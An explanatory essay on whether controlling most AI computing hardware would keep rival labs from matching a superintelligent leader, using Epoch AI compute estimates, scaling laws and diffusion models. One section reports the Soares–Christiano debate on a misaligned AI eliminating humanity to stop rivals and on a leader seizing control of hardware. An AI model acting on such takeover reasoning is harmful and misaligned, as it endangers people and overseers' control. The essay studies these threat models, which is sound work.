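# Would owning most of the computing hardware keep rival labs from matching a superintelligent leader?

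## What would it mean for hardware to hold a superintelligence's rivals back?

A superintelligent AI outperforms the best human experts at practically every kind of intellectual work. AI companies train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive, slow to make and unevenly spread. If one company reaches superintelligence well before anyone else, its methods might leak, or a spy might copy the whole trained model. Other companies and governments would then know how to build the system, or have a copy of it. They might still own far fewer chips, and the question is how much that would hold them back.

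The *leader* is the first superintelligent AI together with the hardware it can direct. A *follower* is any lab, company or state that has a less capable AI and is trying to match the leader. *Diffusion* is the spread of algorithms, know-how or trained models from the leader to followers.

### What spreads and what does not

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material a model learns from, and algorithms are the procedures by which it learns. *Compute* is the capacity of AI chips to do the calculations that train and run models. Its usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024. Training produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. A follower who gets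 hold of the leader's weights can run the model without training it. So a follower needs compute, plus either the leader's weights or the algorithms and data to make its own.

Algorithms and weights are very easy to copy. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes a model of ten trillion parameters, which fills 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. A line carrying one gigabit per second would transfer that in about eleven hours. A thief would first have to get past the lab's security, and the lab can watch for an outgoing file of that size. Algorithms are much smaller and harder to guard. RAND, an American policy research organisation, points out that they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through conversation. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm,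 and failed.

A chip that is busy with one lab's calculations cannot do another lab's at the same time, and whoever possesses it can deny everyone else access. Chip supply also responds slowly to demand. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that it takes about three months to train a new frontier model, about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist, and years to build new chip factories. They expect advanced AI to shorten some of these delays, but their order will probably stay the same.

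### What the chips do

Labs use compute in three main ways. *Training* produces a model's weights. *Experiments* test research ideas before the lab commits to a big training run. *Inference* is running a trained model, for customers or for the lab's own work, which increasingly includes AI research.

Training is the best-known use of AI computing hardware, but it takes less of the money than one might guess. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data generation and other research, including unreleased models. Inference requires additional compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip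 Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

This division matters because each kind of leak lets a follower skip a different use of hardware. A follower that learns the leader's algorithms can skip many of the experiments needed to find them. Denain and Wu suggest that such a competitor could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost, but the evidence from their three companies is inconclusive. MiniMax's higher share of spending on training fits the idea, while Z.ai's share does not. A follower that gets the weights can skip the training run as well. It still needs chips for inference, since every model occupies them for as long as it runs, and for the experiments behind the next discovery.

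### Three ways to be weak

A follower might be "weak" because its model is less capable, because it runs fewer or slower copies of an equally capable model, or because it improves more slowly. A *copy* is one running stream of a model's work, and the *capability level* is how capable one copy is, regardless of how many others are running. A chip shortage affects these three weaknesses differently, as a made-up case shows.

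Suppose a leader has 1,000,000 H100e and a follower has 100,000. Each uses half its compute to run copies of its model and half for experiments, and for simplicity, one copy at normal speed occupies one H100e. The follower steals the leader's weights and within a week matches its capability level, so any problem that one of the leader's copies can solve, one of the follower's copies can solve too. But the leader runs 500,000 copies and the follower runs 50,000, so a job that splits neatly into pieces and takes the leader a day will take the follower ten. The follower could make each copy work faster, up to a point, by spreading it over more chips, but it would then run even fewer copies.

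A leader with ten times the follower's compute probably improves less than ten times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns in research. The *research elasticity* is the exponent that determines how much faster research goes when its compute is multiplied. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI rivalry, sets it at one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. The leader's research would then run about 3.2 times as fast as the follower's (the square root of ten). If the labs start level and both work at a steady speed for a year, with no further leaks, the follower ends the year where the leader was after less than four months. Its *lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability level, has grown from nothing to about eight months. Assuming steady speeds favors the follower, since a lab with a better model can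 use it to do research faster.

The outcome is different if the follower gets only the algorithms, because it then has to do the training itself. A run that takes the leader three months would take the follower thirty if each used the same share of its chips. The follower could instead train a smaller, less able model. If the follower has a million H100e of its own but none of the leader's secrets, it can run as many copies as the leader, but of a worse model, perhaps a much worse one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given capability.

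Gan's model shows how leaks and hardware interact when only know-how spreads. Each month the follower gains from its own research and from diffusion, which is set to a fixed share of the gap between it and the leader. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies about 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slow research. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Gan fitted the model to the twelve-month figure, which is a scenario assumption, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and a superintelligent leader may have no reason to stop. The model is more believable on the mechanism, in which leaks help most when a follower is far behind and hardware matters more as it gets close.

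### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that hardware would keep a leader's rivals down goes as follows:

1. The leader directs far more compute than any follower.
2. Compute still limits followers after the leader's algorithms or weights have spread.
3. Followers cannot get enough additional compute in time.
4. A follower limited in this way is too weak to matter to the leader.

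If all of this is true, the leader can be careless with its secrets without losing its lead. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and each could be false for a different reason.

The leader could be ahead in ability without having many more chips than its rivals. Organisations outside the race may also hold a good deal of compute, and they could join the race or lend to labs already in it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One lab could still become dominant later, since the biggest labs' compute was growing faster than the total.

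Compute might also stop limiting followers if the leader's discoveries let AI train and run on so few chips that a follower's smaller stock was enough for anything worth doing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why greater efficiency does not close the gap by itself. A better algorithm lets a small developer reach a level of performance that previously only larger developers had the compute for, but it also lets a large developer get further with its own compute. They allow for an exception where extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left a leader little room to improve. Nobody knows whether superintelligence has a similar ceiling, or how high it would be.

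The record of ordinary AI companies fits this picture fairly well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that new frontier capabilities will be widely available in less than a year, while *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that nobody is likely to stay at the frontier without rapidly growing compute. So followers reach a given level of capability, but the leader has moved ahead by then. However, both findings are about how capable the models are. A follower could match the leader's models, by theft or by waiting, and still have too few chips to run many copies.

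In the third premise, "in time" means roughly "before the leader has made its position safe". Davidson and colleagues describe one scenario in which AI improves its own software so quickly that most of the change happens within months. Whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms then pulls ahead, and no rival can build a chip factory fast enough to respond. In another scenario, software runs into limits and further progress needs better chips and more factories. That takes much longer and gives a share of the power to countries with semiconductor plants or a strong industrial base. Even in the fast scenario, a follower may still have a chance if it can rent, pool or seize existing chips instead of building new ones.

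A follower short of chips could be weaker than the leader in every sense above and still be able to do something the leader would have to take seriously. It could run fewer copies than the leader and still run a very large number. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Jason Li estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models. One per cent of that hardware would run between about 330,000 and 1.7 million. Some kinds of harm also don't require many copies. Pilz and colleagues give the example of poisons. Even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed.

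### Why the size of the lead matters

People ask this question partly because they worry about a *misaligned* leader, an AI whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that such an AI would have a reason to get rid of humanity even if people posed no direct threat to it. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real competitor. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to remove people than to monitor them well enough to catch every attempt.

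The strength of this motive depends partly on how much hardware a rival needs. If a serious rival needs a data centre that draws tens of megawatts, the leader only has to watch a few large, conspicuous buildings and could perhaps leave everyone else alone. If a few racks of chips in a basement are enough, monitoring is much harder and Soares's argument is stronger.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a reply to Soares. He argued that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so fear of humans gives it little reason to kill them. He thought a more likely cause of mass death was conflict between powerful AIs, in which each side takes whatever it needs to win, including what people need to live. On this view too, much depends on whether the leader has near-equals and for how long. Soares answered that a single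 AI would probably gain a decisive advantage soon enough to keep any such fight short.

Both sides of that exchange picture an AI that is free to use its resources. The four-premise argument also assumes that the leader can direct the hardware its lab uses, either with permission or by taking control of it. This is a substantial assumption, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most likely leaders, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, which could in principle cut them off.

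## Who owns the hardware, and who uses it?

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, each can own almost no hardware and still have more compute at its disposal than nearly anyone.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the compute it could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All the leading AI chips sold by then added up to about 20 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, or roughly five million H100e, and nearly four million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs. A significant minority of the total belongs to smaller owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other".

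Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

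### What each lab has to work with

We can't use national totals to compare a leading lab with its rivals, because each country's chips are spread across many companies. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing hardware five American labs use, whether they own it, rent it or get it from a parent company. The table gives its central estimates in H100e. For December 2025, the table also shows a range that Epoch AI gives a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

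| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% range, December 2025 | OpenAI's compute divided by this lab's, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.8 |
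| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.8 |

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as the fifth-place lab, and only about 10% more than Google DeepMind. The estimated ranges for the top four all overlap, so Google DeepMind may have been ahead. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, though the top of its range overlaps the bottom of Meta's.

Gaps of this size would slow a rival down without crippling it. On Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute, a lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute does research about 1.2 times as fast. If the two start level, the rival is about two months behind after a year. It would be about five months behind with a 2.8-fold gap and about eight months behind with a tenfold gap. If SpaceXAI got hold of OpenAI's weights, it could run about a third as many copies as OpenAI, assuming both used the same share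 of their chips to run them.

So at the end of 2025, no lab in the table satisfied the first premise of the hardware argument, that the leader has far more compute than any follower.

The premise fits Chinese labs much better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so there are no comparable figures for DeepSeek or Alibaba. But all of China's companies together owned about 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, or one million, which is roughly as much as Anthropic alone was using. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which predates these estimates, put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1%. One per cent of the total at the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100e, about a ninth of what OpenAI had. China's share has been shrinking, so a reasonable guess is that a lab like DeepSeek has a tenth of a frontier lab's compute or less. The big Chinese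 internet companies may well have more.

AI Futures Project also points out that AI progress depends on how much compute a single project has. China would be a much stronger follower if it pooled its chips in one national project, since 2.8 million H100e is more than any American lab was using at the end of 2025.

### How good are these estimates?

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a different method for almost every lab.

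OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. How much compute this represents depends on the chips. An H100, with its share of the server and surrounding equipment, needs about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore provide 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate falls between these figures because it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the published power figure includes cooling and other overheads,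 which would mean fewer chips.

Epoch AI checked this result against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that spending implies about 1.64 million H100e, which is very close to the original result. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending implied about 506,000 H100e and power implied about 384,000.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so it is not a neutral source. The figure also seems high given reported spending, because 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for its chips, many of which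 Amazon and Google designed. Two Amazon campuses that Anthropic probably has mostly to itself held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the least certain, since both labs share chips with the rest of their companies. Epoch AI starts with the five million H100e that Google owned, subtracts about 30% for chips that were not yet running, and assigns DeepMind 46% of the remainder. The right share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, but that business includes selling DeepMind's models to companies. Nobody outside Meta knows how many chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI's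 range for the AI lab, which it calls "vibe-sy", is between 33% and 80% of Meta's working chips.

SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX, which now owns the lab, has disclosed a good deal about them. Even so, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 635,000 H100e in its documentation and 615,000 in the announcement.

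Estimates of OpenAI's hardware also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI leaves these chips out. OpenAI may have no power to move them to research, so they probably shouldn't count as hardware that a leader could direct.

The H100e is also a crude unit. Epoch AI converts chips to H100e using the manufacturer's figure for peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This ignores *memory bandwidth*, how fast a chip can read its memory, which usually limits how fast a model produces text. It also ignores the quality of the connections between chips. Two labs with the same number of H100e might therefore run quite different numbers of copies of a model.

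The order of the labs is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would change the general picture. Even the top of Google DeepMind's range is less than five times the bottom of SpaceXAI's.

### One big site or many

A lab's total compute limits how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments it can do. A single large training run also requires its chips to work closely together.

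Training repeats the same step a huge number of times. In each step, groups of chips each take a portion of the data and calculate how the weights should change. The groups then combine their adjustments so they all begin the next step with the same weights. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the chips in each group split the model among themselves and constantly pass intermediate results to one another. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle.

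Connections within a building are much faster than connections between cities. Suppose two distant sites train a model of one trillion parameters together, and each step takes 20 seconds of calculation. At two bytes per parameter, each site's adjustments to the model fill two terabytes, which take 16 seconds to send over a line carrying one terabit per second. If the sites exchanged adjustments after every step and waited for each exchange to finish, training would take almost twice as long. Exchanging them only once every hundred steps would add less than 1% to the training time, but the sites' versions of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so they might learn less from the same amount of calculation.

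Labs train across several sites when they need to. Google reported in 2023 that it had used multiple data centres to train Gemini Ultra, then its largest model. Some kinds of training also need much less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever worked. Separate sites can produce those attempts independently. Serving users and running small experiments don't need a giant site.

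A company that owns more compute than a rival may still have less at its largest site. Google owns far more compute than SpaceX, but the biggest Google site on a list kept by Epoch AI had about 310,000 H100e in mid-2026, while SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 1.1 million. Google's sites are often close together, however. Four of them in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had a combined 510,000 or so H100e by June 2026. With good enough connections, they could run a job almost half the size of one that filled Colossus 2.

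Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. Training runs don't necessarily use a whole site. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of 2024. It later used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, according to Epoch AI, even though it had built a cluster of 100,000. The leading labs say little about their current runs, which are probably much larger.

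Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100e, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If the chips at both sites worked equally efficiently, a calculation that took Colossus 2 a week would take Horinger about fourteen weeks.

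The estimate comes mostly from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Water vapour above cooling towers and coloured smears around moving fans helped them tell which buildings were running. They assumed Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, mainly the Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of an H100's performance. They could not see the chips, and their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

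Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. An Alibaba site at Zhangbei may be larger than they allow for, since Epoch AI's June list put it at about 130,000 H100e, which would be 12% of Colossus 2.

Although Horinger is comparatively small, it has five times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and in August 2026 it reached the size of the world's largest site in August 2024. A follower with a site like this could train a serious model, particularly if it had better algorithms than anyone had in 2024. But it would need more than three years to repeat a training run that used a million H100e for three months.

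The gap also looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so Horinger would fall from 7% of the largest site to about 4%. China has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. Export controls hold Huawei back, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect the company to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

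### Is the hardware becoming more concentrated?

The rise from 63% to 71% shows that compute is moving towards the biggest owners. It is also moving towards the biggest labs. The central estimates for the five labs at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but some of those chips were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI puts the working total at about 16 million if chips take three months to start running, and about 12 million if they take six. The five labs would then have had between 38% and 51% of the working total.

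OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, the two companies start with 20% and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

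This probably can't go on for the full five years without a drastic change in the economy. Once the top labs use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep growing fourfold, that spending would have to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A superintelligence might bring about that growth, but the labs couldn't count on it beforehand.

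Even in this illustration, two companies share the 80%, so each would have a rival of about its own size, though outsiders would be far behind. One lab would also have to outgrow the other top labs to be far ahead of everyone, and the evidence for that is mixed. The ratio between the first and fifth labs in the table rose from about 2.1 at the end of 2024 to 2.8 a year later, while OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic shrank from about 1.8 times to 1.5. The estimates are rough enough that either change might not be real.

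Complete figures for 2026 don't exist yet, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both been buying heavily. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI in May expected each company to have five or six gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2026. If they are right, the two companies will have roughly equal power capacity, though not necessarily equal compute.

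SpaceX, by contrast, has started renting chips to its competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100e from October. Colossus 1 is about the same size, so Anthropic gained more than three times the compute of Huawei's entire Horinger campus in a single contract.

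## If the algorithms spread, does a lab with less hardware still fall behind?

If the leader's algorithms leak but its weights do not, a follower knows how to build the leader's model but has to train its own on whatever chips it has. Many AI labs are already in a milder version of this position. They read the leading labs' papers, hire their staff and study their products, but have far less compute. Their record is the best available evidence on whether know-how can make up for a lack of hardware.

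### What an efficiency gain does for each side

A better algorithm lets more developers reach a given capability level, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also raises the level a developer can reach on a fixed budget, which they call the *performance effect*. Cheaper chips have the same two effects. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

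In a simple example, a leader has 100 units of compute for training and a follower has 10. Training an AI that can program competently takes 10 units, one that can do expert research takes 100, and a superintelligence takes 1,000. So the follower can train the programmer and the leader can train the researcher. Then both labs learn a new algorithm that is ten times as efficient, and the three models take 1, 10 and 100 units. The follower can now train the researcher, but the leader can train the superintelligence.

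The follower has gained a lot, since it now has what the leader had before. But it can still train only what the leader could train with a tenth of its own compute. Another tenfold gain would give the follower a superintelligence too, but by then the leader could train something better, if anything better is possible.

Pilz and colleagues reach this result by assuming that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from each discovery, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. None of these assumptions is quite true. The biggest developers have increased their spending faster than others and become more secretive about their methods, which widens the gap, but they also sell access to their models, and a few publish the weights, which narrows it.

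### Do the returns to compute run out?

A fixed tenfold gap in compute might matter less and less as models improve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models in the world. Their argument rests on a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's *loss* from the compute that went into training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. The formula is:

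L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here L is the loss and C is the number of calculations in the training run. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the second term by about 30%. For a run of 10²⁰ calculations, which Gundlach and colleagues price at about $1,000, using ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.26. For a run of 10²⁶ calculations, it lowers the loss by only 0.03.

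Gundlach and colleagues then replace the fixed tenfold gap with one that keeps growing. They compare a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training with one that increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. According to the formula, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then starts to shrink. After ten years it is below 0.09, even though the bigger developer is then spending over 300,000 times as much. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the difference takes about ten years to peak.

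Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so its importance here depends largely on whether it tracks the abilities people would want from a superintelligence. It tracks some of them. Gundlach and colleagues find that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rise in a regular way as loss falls. They also work out how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The judge would need about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) if the models' losses differed by 0.26, and about 90, which is still only a paragraph, if they differed by 0.03.

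But average loss can hide large differences in ability. Very little ordinary text depends on arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic barely lowers its average loss. The same could be true of learning to design a weapon or find a flaw in a rival's software. In a contest, the stronger side can also look for situations the weaker side handles badly, so a small average difference may decide the outcome.

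The formula may also fit superintelligence poorly, because it describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Labs now also train models by reinforcement learning and on data that other models produce. A model trained in these ways can learn things that no human wrote down, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument still holds.

The data collected on real models doesn't settle the matter either. The best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use had moved much closer to the best models at any price. But the gap looked constant or growing when models were compared by size, which is a rough guide to training compute.

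### The same gap can shrink and grow

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the same models, the gap between a rich and a poor developer can close on one measure of ability and widen on another.

Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. The follower's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The leader has ten times the compute, which under the scaling law above would make its error rate about 30% lower than the follower's, or 0.7%. Later, better algorithms and chips cut both error rates tenfold.

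| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Early: success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Early: longest task with a 50% chance of success | 69 steps | 99 steps |
| Later: success on a 10-step task | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Later: longest task with a 50% chance of success | 693 steps | 990 steps |

The leader's advantage on the ten-step task shrinks from almost three percentage points to 0.3, but its lead in the longest task each model can manage grows from 30 steps to nearly 300. The difference between the models would soon stop mattering to someone who only needs short tasks done, but it would matter a lot to someone who wants an AI to run a year-long research project.

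Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leader and follower eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, even if the leader's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than the follower's. On a measure with no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

"In the end" may be a long time away, since gaps of this kind usually widen before they close. Some rewards also go to whoever is better, even if only slightly. In chess, a cheap phone can beat the human world champion, so extra hardware no longer helps anyone who just wants to beat humans, but a slightly stronger program still consistently beats a weaker one. Similarly, a follower that wants to cure a disease may not care that the leader's model is better, but the leader's advantage could last if the follower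 has to defend its computers against the leader.

### How much of the frontier is compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tries to separate the contributions of hardware and technique, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted an equation that splits the score into the effects of compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. The release date effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", which includes better data, better engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. To compare these effects, the researchers estimated how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

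The researchers attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. The best model at the start of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times the compute. Shared progress over the same period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They estimate that the growth in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, because GPT-4.5 used its compute rather inefficiently for an OpenAI model.

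Their equation implies that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after correcting for lucky guesses. With that advantage and the same techniques, a leader would score about 69% when the follower scores 50%, and about 95% when the follower scores 90%.

Technique matters much more for smaller models. Nvidia got the most from its compute, just ahead of Microsoft, and was 61 times as efficient as a baseline group of small developers. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as that group. Models from a single company also varied, with those near the top of the range using compute about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

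A 61-fold advantage in efficiency would more than offset a tenfold disadvantage in hardware. However, the largest differences in efficiency come from small models, which may be efficient partly because larger models were used to teach them. A follower that has just learned the leader's algorithms is also, at best, equal to the leader in technique.

The study relied on outside guesses of training compute for models from companies such as OpenAI, which don't publish it, but the main result held without those models. The estimates of how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's own techniques contributed are too imprecise to show whether either company really had better techniques than DeepSeek. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and have since come to dominate the frontier. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they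 had, compute was still the biggest factor but explained less of the progress.

### How a lab with a tenth of the compute might keep up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with so much less compute could still compete. They could innovate faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Each strategy narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

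Faster innovation looks like the least promising way for a lab with less hardware to keep up. A shortage of chips does push labs to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several techniques that save compute. A lab with small training runs also risks less when it tries an untested idea. But finding good algorithms takes many experiments, which require chips. The richest labs also pay best. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI made most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models and the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. Some of these advances, such as the transformer, help large training runs more than small ones.

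Labs can copy each other's algorithms quickly. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and some used several times less compute to train them.

In principle, copying could also free up a lot of hardware. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's research compute but puts half of it into its final run, because it already knows what works. Its final run would then use half as much compute as the leader's. No such lab seems to exist yet. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders hasn't spared them the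 work of finding out what to do. And a lab that copied a new method on the day it came out might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish their weights.

*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most convincing of the three. It helps the weaker lab more, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about four billion tokens to distill its reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least ten million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens.

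Epoch AI calls its evidence on how much distillation helps "patchy". Distilling R1 saved several times the training compute on one science test and far more on a mathematics test, which suggests that the savings depend heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human judges preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

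Distillation has limits. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A very small model therefore can't reproduce all of its teacher's abilities. Distillation also probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute of its own. Most importantly, a leader can refuse to sell access to its best model.

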